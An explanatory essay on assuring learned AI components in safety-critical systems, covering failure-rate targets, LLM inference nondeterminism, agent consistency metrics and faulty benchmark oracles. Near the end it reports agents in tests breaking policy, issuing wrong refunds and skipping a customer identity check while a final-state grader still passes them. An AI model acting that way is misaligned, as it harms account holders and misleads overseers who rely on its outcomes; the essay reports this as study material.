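# Engineering predictable performance from opaque, variable AI components

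## What safety engineering asks of a component, and why learned models do not fit

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples are aircraft flight controls, radiation therapy machines, railway brakes and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Engineers have become very good at building them. Based on 2022 figures for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident, according to the U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

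Engineers now put learned models into such systems. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. It may find pedestrians in a car's camera images or interpret scans in a hospital, and it works as one component alongside sensors, conventional software and people. The established methods of safety engineering depend heavily on engineers being able to read how a component makes its decisions, but nobody can read a learned model's decision process well enough to foresee its outputs. Some models also give different outputs when run twice on the same input.

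### From hazards to an assurance case

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines the conventional process. It starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. In one common method, HAZOP, the team considers each of the system's outputs and asks what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. In automatic emergency braking for cars, the running example in *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a missing brake command may kill a cyclist, and an unnecessary one is dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

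Once the team knows the hazards, it changes the design to remove them or, if it can't, to make them rarer or milder. If the hazard is fire, engineers first try to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. If they can't, they add a suppression system and must then analyse what happens when it fails.

After some rounds of this, the engineers write requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world and under what conditions. A requirement for the brakes might be that, below a given speed and on a wet or dry road, the car stops before reaching a pedestrian ahead. The stated conditions make up the operational design domain. The engineers then write a specification of which components the system has, what each must do and how they connect. Programmers and hardware engineers implement the specification. At any stage the team may find a new hazard and have to return to the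 requirements.

Validation establishes that a system meeting the requirements would be safe. Verification has three parts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the specification covers the requirements, and correctness means that the implementation matches the specification. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation that isn't required, such as unused functions in a software library, does no harm.

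The engineers set all this out in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim is about the whole system. Subclaims support it, and evidence such as test results and code analyses supports the subclaims. An assessor can then challenge any step.

Such a case depends heavily on people understanding the design. No feasible amount of testing can by itself show that a system meets the failure rates aviation requires, so engineers also examine how the system works. They gain confidence that it contains few or no faults, and infer that failures will be rare. If nobody can examine the design, that inference is unsupported.

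### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that people mix up in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time before it produces one.

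Suppose a programmer stores a train's speed in a memory field that cannot hold a number above 255. That mistake is the fault, and it is dormant as long as the train stays below 256 kilometres an hour. When the train first goes faster, the stored speed wraps round to nearly zero, and that wrong number is the error. If the controller relies on it and brakes too late, the late braking is the failure.

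Engineers can intervene in this example in three ways. They can avoid the fault through careful design and code checks. They can tolerate it by adding a second speed sensor, which exposes the impossible reading so that the controller switches over before a failure occurs. Or they can manage the failure by making a train stop when it has no trustworthy speed reading, after which staff take it out of service. Bloomfield and Rushby add resilience to this last strategy, meaning recovery even from an unsafe failure, as when a railway revises its signalling after a crash.

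The terms fault, error and failure apply at every level of a system, and a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. When a network labels a pedestrian as a bicycle, the network has failed, but the car may still stop in time.

Bloomfield and Rushby rule out fault avoidance as the main strategy for learned models, because it requires understanding the component better than they consider currently feasible. Fault tolerance remains an option if engineers have stated the safety requirements precisely enough to recognise an error when one occurs. Failure management suits uses where society can accept some failures, but it is little help where the first failure would be irreversible.

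### How rare failures must be

Aviation has the best-known safety targets. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, grades failure conditions by severity and pairs each grade with a probability.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Must be | Average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
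| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion, comes from dividing up an overall accident target. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same figure from the regulator's wording, under which a catastrophic condition should never occur in the life of a whole fleet. The fleet of a modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its life, each about 90 minutes long.

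The number is only part of what the FAA expects. Designers must also assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. (Anyone who turns to the FAA's text should know that "error" there means a human mistake, by a designer, a pilot or a mechanic.)

Road vehicles have no comparable agreed figure. The United States has a little over 10 fatal road accidents per billion miles. A target of one death per billion miles would be about ten times better, and at 30 miles an hour it equals one death in about 33 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept it. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there are involved in about 3,200. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human driving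 would be close to the aviation figure.

Many other industries work from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, or from standards derived from it. It defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies give traffic lights at an intersection as a possible SIL 1 system and fly-by-wire flight control as SIL 4. For functions in continuous or frequent use, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead uses the probability of failure when called on. A glossary from the instrument maker PR electronics puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Ladkin (2008) notes that Britain's safety regulator uses the standard to judge whether a system's risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which English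 law requires.

### How a network gets its behaviour

Most learned models in this field are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations. A network that classifies images takes an image's brightness values as input. It multiplies them by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers. It then outputs a score for each label, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". A large network has millions or billions of parameters.

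A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets those parameters. The developers collect images, have people label them, and choose a loss function, a formula that turns the network's mistakes on these images into a single number. The algorithm runs the images through the network, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. As the National Academies point out, the loss rarely reaches zero. Even when it does, nothing guarantees that the network will be right on the next image.

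Training produces a list of numbers that happened to work on the examples. An engineer can point to a line in a conventional program and name the requirement it serves, but a network has no such lines. It may also learn patterns that nobody intended. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. The developers could not have found this by reading the parameters, since no parameter means "snow" in any way a person could look up.

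Learned models make all three verification tasks harder. The nearest thing to a specification is the set of training examples, which the National Academies observe will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The check of specification against requirements therefore has gaps from the start. The trained network often disagrees with some of its own examples, so it doesn't strictly match even that specification. The third task is to show that whatever the requirements did not call for is harmless. Engineers can't isolate those unrequired functions to check them, because no one can separate the part of the network that recognises bears from the part that recognises snow.

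Rueß and Burton listed four things that conventional safety engineering assumes: a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes testing meaningful, a well-defined operating context, and a complete specification before operation begins. Emergency braking can't rely on a human taking over, because people react too slowly. Unforeseen things turn up on open roads, so the operating context isn't well defined and the specification can't be complete. They also argue that AI systems lose testability because they allow nondeterminism. This is true of some models but false of many others, and the difference is important enough to need separate terms.

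### Opaque, stochastic, inaccurate, unpredictable

People often use these four words interchangeably when they complain about learned models. They name different defects, with different remedies.

A component is opaque when people cannot understand its decision process well enough to predict its outputs, as with the bear-and-dog classifier. Opacity depends on how well people understand the model, so better tools could reduce it without changing the model's outputs.

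A component is stochastic when it can give different outputs for the same input. A language model is usually stochastic because it computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Inaccuracy is how often a component's outputs are wrong. The National Academies report that models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is also inaccurate, but anyone who knows about the error can correct for it.

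A component is unpredictable when people cannot tell in advance what it will do. Researchers added a pattern to a photograph of a school bus, too faint for the human eye to notice, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled the result an ostrich. AlexNet is deterministic, so it would give that picture the same label every time, but nobody who had seen it classify ordinary buses would have foreseen the mistake.

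A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how easily observers could mistake a classifier's response to changing input for randomness. An autonomous Uber car struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's perception system had switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. The scene in front of the sensors was constantly changing, and even a fully deterministic classifier can switch labels when its input changes.

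Radioactive decay is the reverse case. Each atom decays at random, so no one can tell when a given atom will decay, but the total for a large number of atoms is highly predictable. If each of a trillion atoms has an even chance of decaying within a certain time, the expected number of decays is half a trillion. The standard deviation is √(10¹² × ½ × ½), or 500,000, which is one part in a million of the expected number.

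This is encouraging for anyone working with a component whose individual failures can't be predicted, since a bound on the overall failure rate may be all the system needs. But the calculation depends on atoms decaying independently and with a constant probability. Neither condition is guaranteed for a fleet of cars running the same network. A single unfamiliar kind of vehicle can cause the same wrong output in every car that meets it, and the inputs may change from one season to the next.

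### The gap in numbers

The National Academies committee studied learned components in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, but not chatbots, as of the end of 2024. It compared an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

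This comparison is rough. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper and counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. It is also a rate per image, while safety targets usually count failures per hour. Compared directly, the two figures differ by a factor of 30 million. But a camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and 3 percent of those is 1,080 wrong labels, so the gap per hour is far wider. Most wrong labels harm nobody, however. For example, the label may name the wrong kind of tree, or the next image may be labeled correctly. The real gap depends on how many component failures become system failures, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Still, the classifier clearly falls short of the baseline. Even one that was right on 99.99 percent of images would be wrong once in 10,000, which is five powers of ten short on the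 direct comparison, the more favorable of the two.

The committee's explanation of why learned components fall short is sounder than its arithmetic. Training lowers the average loss, so a network can do well on common situations but badly on rare ones, where many accidents happen. The committee also found that engineers cannot check some of the assumptions behind a learned component before they use it. A detector for unfamiliar objects, for instance, is only as good as its developers' guess about how future objects will be unfamiliar. The committee found, too, that machine-learning researchers mostly study components in isolation and rarely write formal specifications, while safety engineers work to standards that require traceable and interpretable parts. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, states that the models'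 inner workings are not transparent to users and that their predictions come with no safety guarantees.

The committee saw two ways forward. Designers can accept the component's failures and build a system that catches them, for example by adding radar for the moments when the camera is wrong. Or researchers can improve the component so that it flags uncertain outputs and maintains a verified accuracy in every condition it is meant for. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as the ends of a spectrum, which runs from assurance cases that give the model no credit and rest on simpler parts that guard it to cases that give the model full credit.

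Where a design can sit on that spectrum depends on which properties of the model engineers can establish without interpreting its internals, and how strongly. They can run the model, measure it or prove things about its arithmetic. They might want it to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, keep its failure rate below a set limit, or attach a reliable confidence estimate to each answer. Support for such properties varies widely in strength. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak at failure rates around one in a thousand, modest at one in a million and strong at one in a billion.

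## Getting the same output from the same input

Repeatability, the simplest property to ask of a component, means that two runs on the same input give the same output. Image classifiers are usually repeatable, but language models usually aren't, partly because their developers add randomness on purpose and partly because of how companies run them.

### Drawing the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

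pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a small example with a customer-service agent. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as looking up an order, and receives the result. In the example, the model has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

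| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for details | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the random draw makes the agent look up the order in about 64 percent of runs and escalate the case in about 20 percent. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so two runs that choose different tokens here may end with different decisions about the refund.

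This kind of randomness is easy to control. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If an engineer fixes the seed and everything else stays the same, the run repeats exactly. An engineer can also set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

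### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, a model doesn't draw its tokens at random, so the same prompt should produce the same output every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, produced 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at this setting. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

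The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Then (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. A language model computes many long sums for each token. The discrepancies are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "have" led "know" by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent in one run, while "know" was ahead in another.

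Thinking Machines Lab argues that the common explanation for why the order of the additions changes from run to run is wrong for language models. That explanation, given by Yuan and colleagues, is that a graphics chip (GPU) runs many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. But nearly all the operations a model uses to produce text are written so that finishing order doesn't affect the sum. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time.

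Other people's requests change the order of the sums. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and to keep the chip busy it divides up the sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server is deterministic in the sense that if exactly the same requests arrived together again, every output would be the same. But a user can't see or control the other requests, so for that user the same input gives varying output.

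Most of the resulting differences are in wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always taking the highest-scoring token. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. A single changed token can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared outputs from a busy server with outputs from requests processed alone. The two typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly at all after the first difference.

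Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. These runs used a 16-bit number format that is common in practice. With 32-bit numbers the variation nearly vanished, because finer rounding rarely reverses a near-tie, although it still can.

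### Fixing the order of the sums

Batch-invariant computation removes the effect of server load on the output. Engineers rewrite the server's low-level routines to add up the numbers for a given request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. After Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts it generated from the same prompt about Feynman were identical.

This method is slower because the server gives up some of the optimizations that keep the chip busy. In the company's test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 in the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon adopted the method. Gond and colleagues then found that a server producing 931 tokens a second on 11 ordinary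 requests slowed to 415 if just one of them needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Their alternative generates text at full speed and then recomputes short stretches of it in batches of a fixed size. Where the two versions differ, the server discards the text from that point and continues from the recomputed version. It runs this check only on requests that need repeatable output.

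By November 2026, making output repeatable no longer slowed a server much. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of the fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation arises when the server switches between routines as the batch size changes, so their system fixes the choice of routine in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. It also works with random sampling. When the researchers drew 512 answers at a temperature of 1 with fixed seeds, every answer repeated exactly after they changed the batch. An engineer can therefore replay any run even when the component is random by design.

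The guarantee holds only within one deployment, with the same model, hardware and settings. Large models are often split across several GPUs, and changing the number of GPUs can change the output even at temperature zero, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Batch-invariant routines alone don't prevent this, so they wrote additional routines that do.

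Most customers rent a model over the internet and control none of this. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a seed cannot normally fix the model version, the batch or the numerical routines that a provider uses. The provider may also change any of these without notice, so that an identical request goes to a different component. An agent's output may also vary because a web page or database row it reads has changed between runs. To replay a run, engineers have to record what each tool returned and supply those results again.

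### Measuring consistency

Where exact repetition isn't available, or isn't necessary, engineers can measure how often repeated runs end the same way. Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds at a particular task on any one run. Three measures use it, each averaged over all the tasks in a test:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For independent runs it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
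- pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, which is pᵏ.
- Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents are each right 90 percent of the time. Agent A always solves the same 90 percent of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has a 90 percent chance of solving each task.

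| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

These agents can get the same ordinary accuracy score, but they call for different designs. With Agent A, engineers can find out which tasks fail and send those to a person. Agent B has no fixed set of failing tasks, but a second attempt will usually work if something can detect that the first one failed. If each success matters and nobody is checking, Agent B is a much worse choice for repeated work.

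Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in the original study of τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work, GPT-4o succeeded on 60 percent of single runs but had a pass^8 of only 25 percent. An agent like B, with a 60 percent chance on every task, would have scored under 2 percent. GPT-4o, now an old model, must have solved some tasks nearly every time and many others only sometimes.

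### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In the broadest study of these properties, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They borrowed four concerns from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with disturbances, whether it can predict its own failures, and how bad those failures are.

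They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also took 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 with faulty answer keys or other errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, to remove sampling as a source of variation.

The researchers then disturbed the agents in several ways. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 percent of the agent's tool calls, or changed the format of the data, for example by writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. For each disturbance, the robustness score is the agent's accuracy under it divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. After each task,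 the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to check a customer's identity.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and newer models weren't reliably better on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Their running time and cost also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another possible explanation is that weak models often fail the same task every time, which the measure scores as perfectly consistent.

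Most models coped well with the injected faults and the changed formats, though this may reflect the test's design as much as the models' ability. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent, before reporting a failure. Only about 2 percent of all calls would then end in a failure the agent has to handle. Rewritten instructions caused more trouble, and models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost.

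Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to tasks that succeed, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model's average confidence can therefore roughly match its success rate even if its confidence on each task is a poor guide to which tasks will fail. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

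The group combined consistency, robustness and the confidence results into one overall score. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but the score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The group left rule violations out of the score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

The study has several limits, most of which are listed in the paper. Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each model ran inside only one agent program per set. The judge of rule-breaking was itself a language model. Running at temperature zero probably makes agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, where a higher setting may give better accuracy. Using only five runs per task also makes inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded on every task exactly half the time should score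 0 for consistency, but the published formula gives it about 0.2 on average, because five runs often split unevenly by chance. The scores are also not failure rates in the engineering sense. The researchers say that a failure rate needs an agreed definition of failure and a known operational profile, and that agents so far have neither.

A more basic objection is that measuring reliability separately is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, since an agent that is always right is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder. Without perfect accuracy, two agents that are equally accurate can still behave as differently as A and B.

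The reply is right, but it matters less as accuracy rises. The minimum outcome consistency is 0.04 for an agent with 60 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent, so at high accuracy a separate measure of consistency adds little. Consistency still matters over long runs of work. An agent that succeeds at every task with probability 0.99 has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, whereas an agent that always fails the same 1 percent of tasks can be kept off those tasks.

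### Repeatable and still wrong

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. An engineer who can reproduce a failure can change one thing at a time until it disappears. Without repeatability, a run that succeeds after a change might have succeeded anyway. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only when particular requests share a batch, which are very hard to find if the batch can't be held fixed. Auditors, or anyone else with the same deployment, can also rerun a request to check that the model produced the recorded output. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning is still a failure, so an agent's record should include the intermediate steps.

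Consistency is also a limited clue to correctness. Mehta ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Agents were right 82 to 87 percent of the time when they took no more than two different routes in their ten runs on a question, and 41 to 65 percent of the time when they took four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes. The link also depends on what varies. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that chose the same tools in the same order on each run were right 90 percent of the time, against 61 percent for those that didn't, but differences in the details they passed to the tools had no clear relation to success.

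Comparing repeated runs doesn't reveal an error when an agent makes the same mistake every time. In Mehta's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved consistently on 61 percent of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25 percent for the less consistent Llama 3.1 70B. Neither voting over repeated runs nor making the arithmetic repeatable can correct such errors. When Xin and colleagues ran the school mathematics problems in SGLang's deterministic mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B got 84 of the 1,319 wrong, with the same wrong answers at every server load.

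## Deciding which outputs count as wrong

The 84 wrong answers on those school mathematics problems were easy to count because each problem has one right number. Most of the work people give to learned models has no answer key.

The exact definition of correctness is simple enough. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes g for the true function, which assigns the required output to every input, and f for the function the network actually computes. The network is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. Otherwise its probability of failure is

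P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every x for which f(x) ≠ g(x)

where Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use. For a deterministic network, the randomness lies only in which images turn up, so the same network can have a different failure rate in another city.

Nobody knows g. The National Academies ask how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. No one can write down which patterns of brightness values show a car. "Pedestrian" is even harder to specify, because it is unclear whether the word includes a child on a scooter or someone walking a bicycle, as in the Tempe crash. A braking system should count both, because the car must not hit either, but it should not count a life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster. The requirement on the car is fairly clear, and engineers have to derive the network's requirement from it.

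In practice they use a substitute for g. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's output is correct. All the common oracles for learned models are sometimes wrong themselves.

### People as the oracle

The usual oracle is a human label. For object detection, a person draws a box around each object in an image and chooses a label for it. People forget boxes, misplace them or pick the wrong label. When an object is far away or in fog, the image may not contain enough information for anyone to label it correctly.

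Label errors limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If one label in 100 is wrong, a perfect detector would score 99 percent, and a detector that fails once in 10,000 images would score almost the same. A network trained on labels from the same people may also learn their habitual mistakes, which the test would then count as correct.

Tests written by experts have faults too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 168 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The audit flagged a major fault in 137 of the 500 questions it checked from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, but in only 5 of 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The flagged faults are unconfirmed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar audit, run partly by a language model, and says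 experts still need to decide whether that audit's findings are correct.

Asking several experts removes individual slips, but not a mistaken belief that they share. Their verdict also depends on the information they have. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) therefore used several oracles to test a language model that commented on care plans at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients, laboratory tests checked for common conditions, and academic physicians later reviewed some of the written notes. A reviewer who has only the notes can't spot a symptom that the health worker failed to record, and a laboratory test covers only the condition it tests for. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after reading the model's comments and said they were very satisfied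 with the comments, but neither fact shows that the changes were right.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can also serve as the oracle, as when a patient recovers or doesn't. People ultimately care about outcomes, but outcomes come late and depend on much besides the component's output. Acting on an output can also make it impossible to check. If a model predicts a stroke and doctors treat the patient, no one learns whether the stroke would have happened without treatment.

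In a recent medical case, high test scores did not translate into a detectable improvement in patient-reported outcomes. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health gave its clinicians a language-model assistant called AI Consult. In the 39,849 patient visits covered by *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the assistant made fewer clinical errors, but the researchers detected no significant difference in the outcomes that patients reported.

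A later randomised trial of the same assistant included more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. The University of Birmingham's June 2026 statement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. According to ReachMD, a medical news site, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the assistant and 2.0 percent without it.

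The better decisions may still have been useful, since an outcome can be the right one to measure but too rare to judge a component by. About 98 percent of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The whole trial had only about 200 treatment failures, and Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients.

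### Simulators and judge models

In a simulation, the right answer is known because a programmer set up the scene, for example by placing a pedestrian in it. But the results can mislead if the simulated world differs from the real one. Bean and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, who used either one of three language models or another source of information. According to a Nature Asia summary (2026), existing benchmarks and simulated conversations failed to predict the problems that arose with real people. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but a newer model also has no information about a symptom that the user leaves out.

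Another language model can act as the judge. It is cheap and can assess things that are hard to capture in rules. Rabanser and colleagues chose one to grade the harm done by agents because possible harms range from lost data to unauthorised purchases. But engineers then need to know how often the judge is wrong, so they still need human labels for at least a sample of cases. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades, a problem that arises when several models vote as well. For a few tasks, such as producing formal mathematical proofs, a small conventional program can check the output instead.

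### The τ-bench audit

The airline tasks in τ-bench show how much a faulty oracle can distort a measurement. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change bookings. The grading software then compares the final database state with the state the answer key's actions would produce.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed the tasks by hand and listed faults in 24 of the 50. In one, the answer key required the agent to give a passenger $150 for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key included a charge for bags that should have been free, and another had the wrong passengers' names on two bookings. They also found that 31 of the 50 instructions to the simulated customer lacked necessary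 detail.

The researchers corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Revised airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original ranking was uncertain, since a difference of 6 percentage points on 50 tasks is only three tasks, but anyone who used it to choose a model would have rejected the one that ranked first after the changes. The instructions changed along with the answer keys, so the table can't show how much of each gain came from correcting the keys.

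Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 tasks instead of repairing them. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* pages, the public leaderboards for their study, list a best accuracy of 58.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 83.1 percent on the remaining 26. An agent that passed only those 26 would have scored 52 percent on the full set, so the best agents must have passed some of the faulty tasks. Some faults did not affect the grade. For example, one correction only removed two flight searches and a calculation from the key, none of which alters the database. Other passes may have gone to agents that broke the policy in the same way as the key.

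Dropping the faulty tasks also improved calibration, more noticeably than any other measure apart from accuracy, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that always fails an impossible task is already consistent.

The maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original collection as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Resource limits, like wrong answer keys, can cause false failures. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes the repair of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line, where some tasks ran into time, memory or disk limits. The auditors' remedy, which applies to any test of a component, is to first run a solution known to be correct and check that it passes reliably within the limits.

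### Correct answers from unsound processes

A grader that checks only the final database can pass an agent that took an unacceptable step to get there. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. No harm results because the caller is the account holder, but anyone who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

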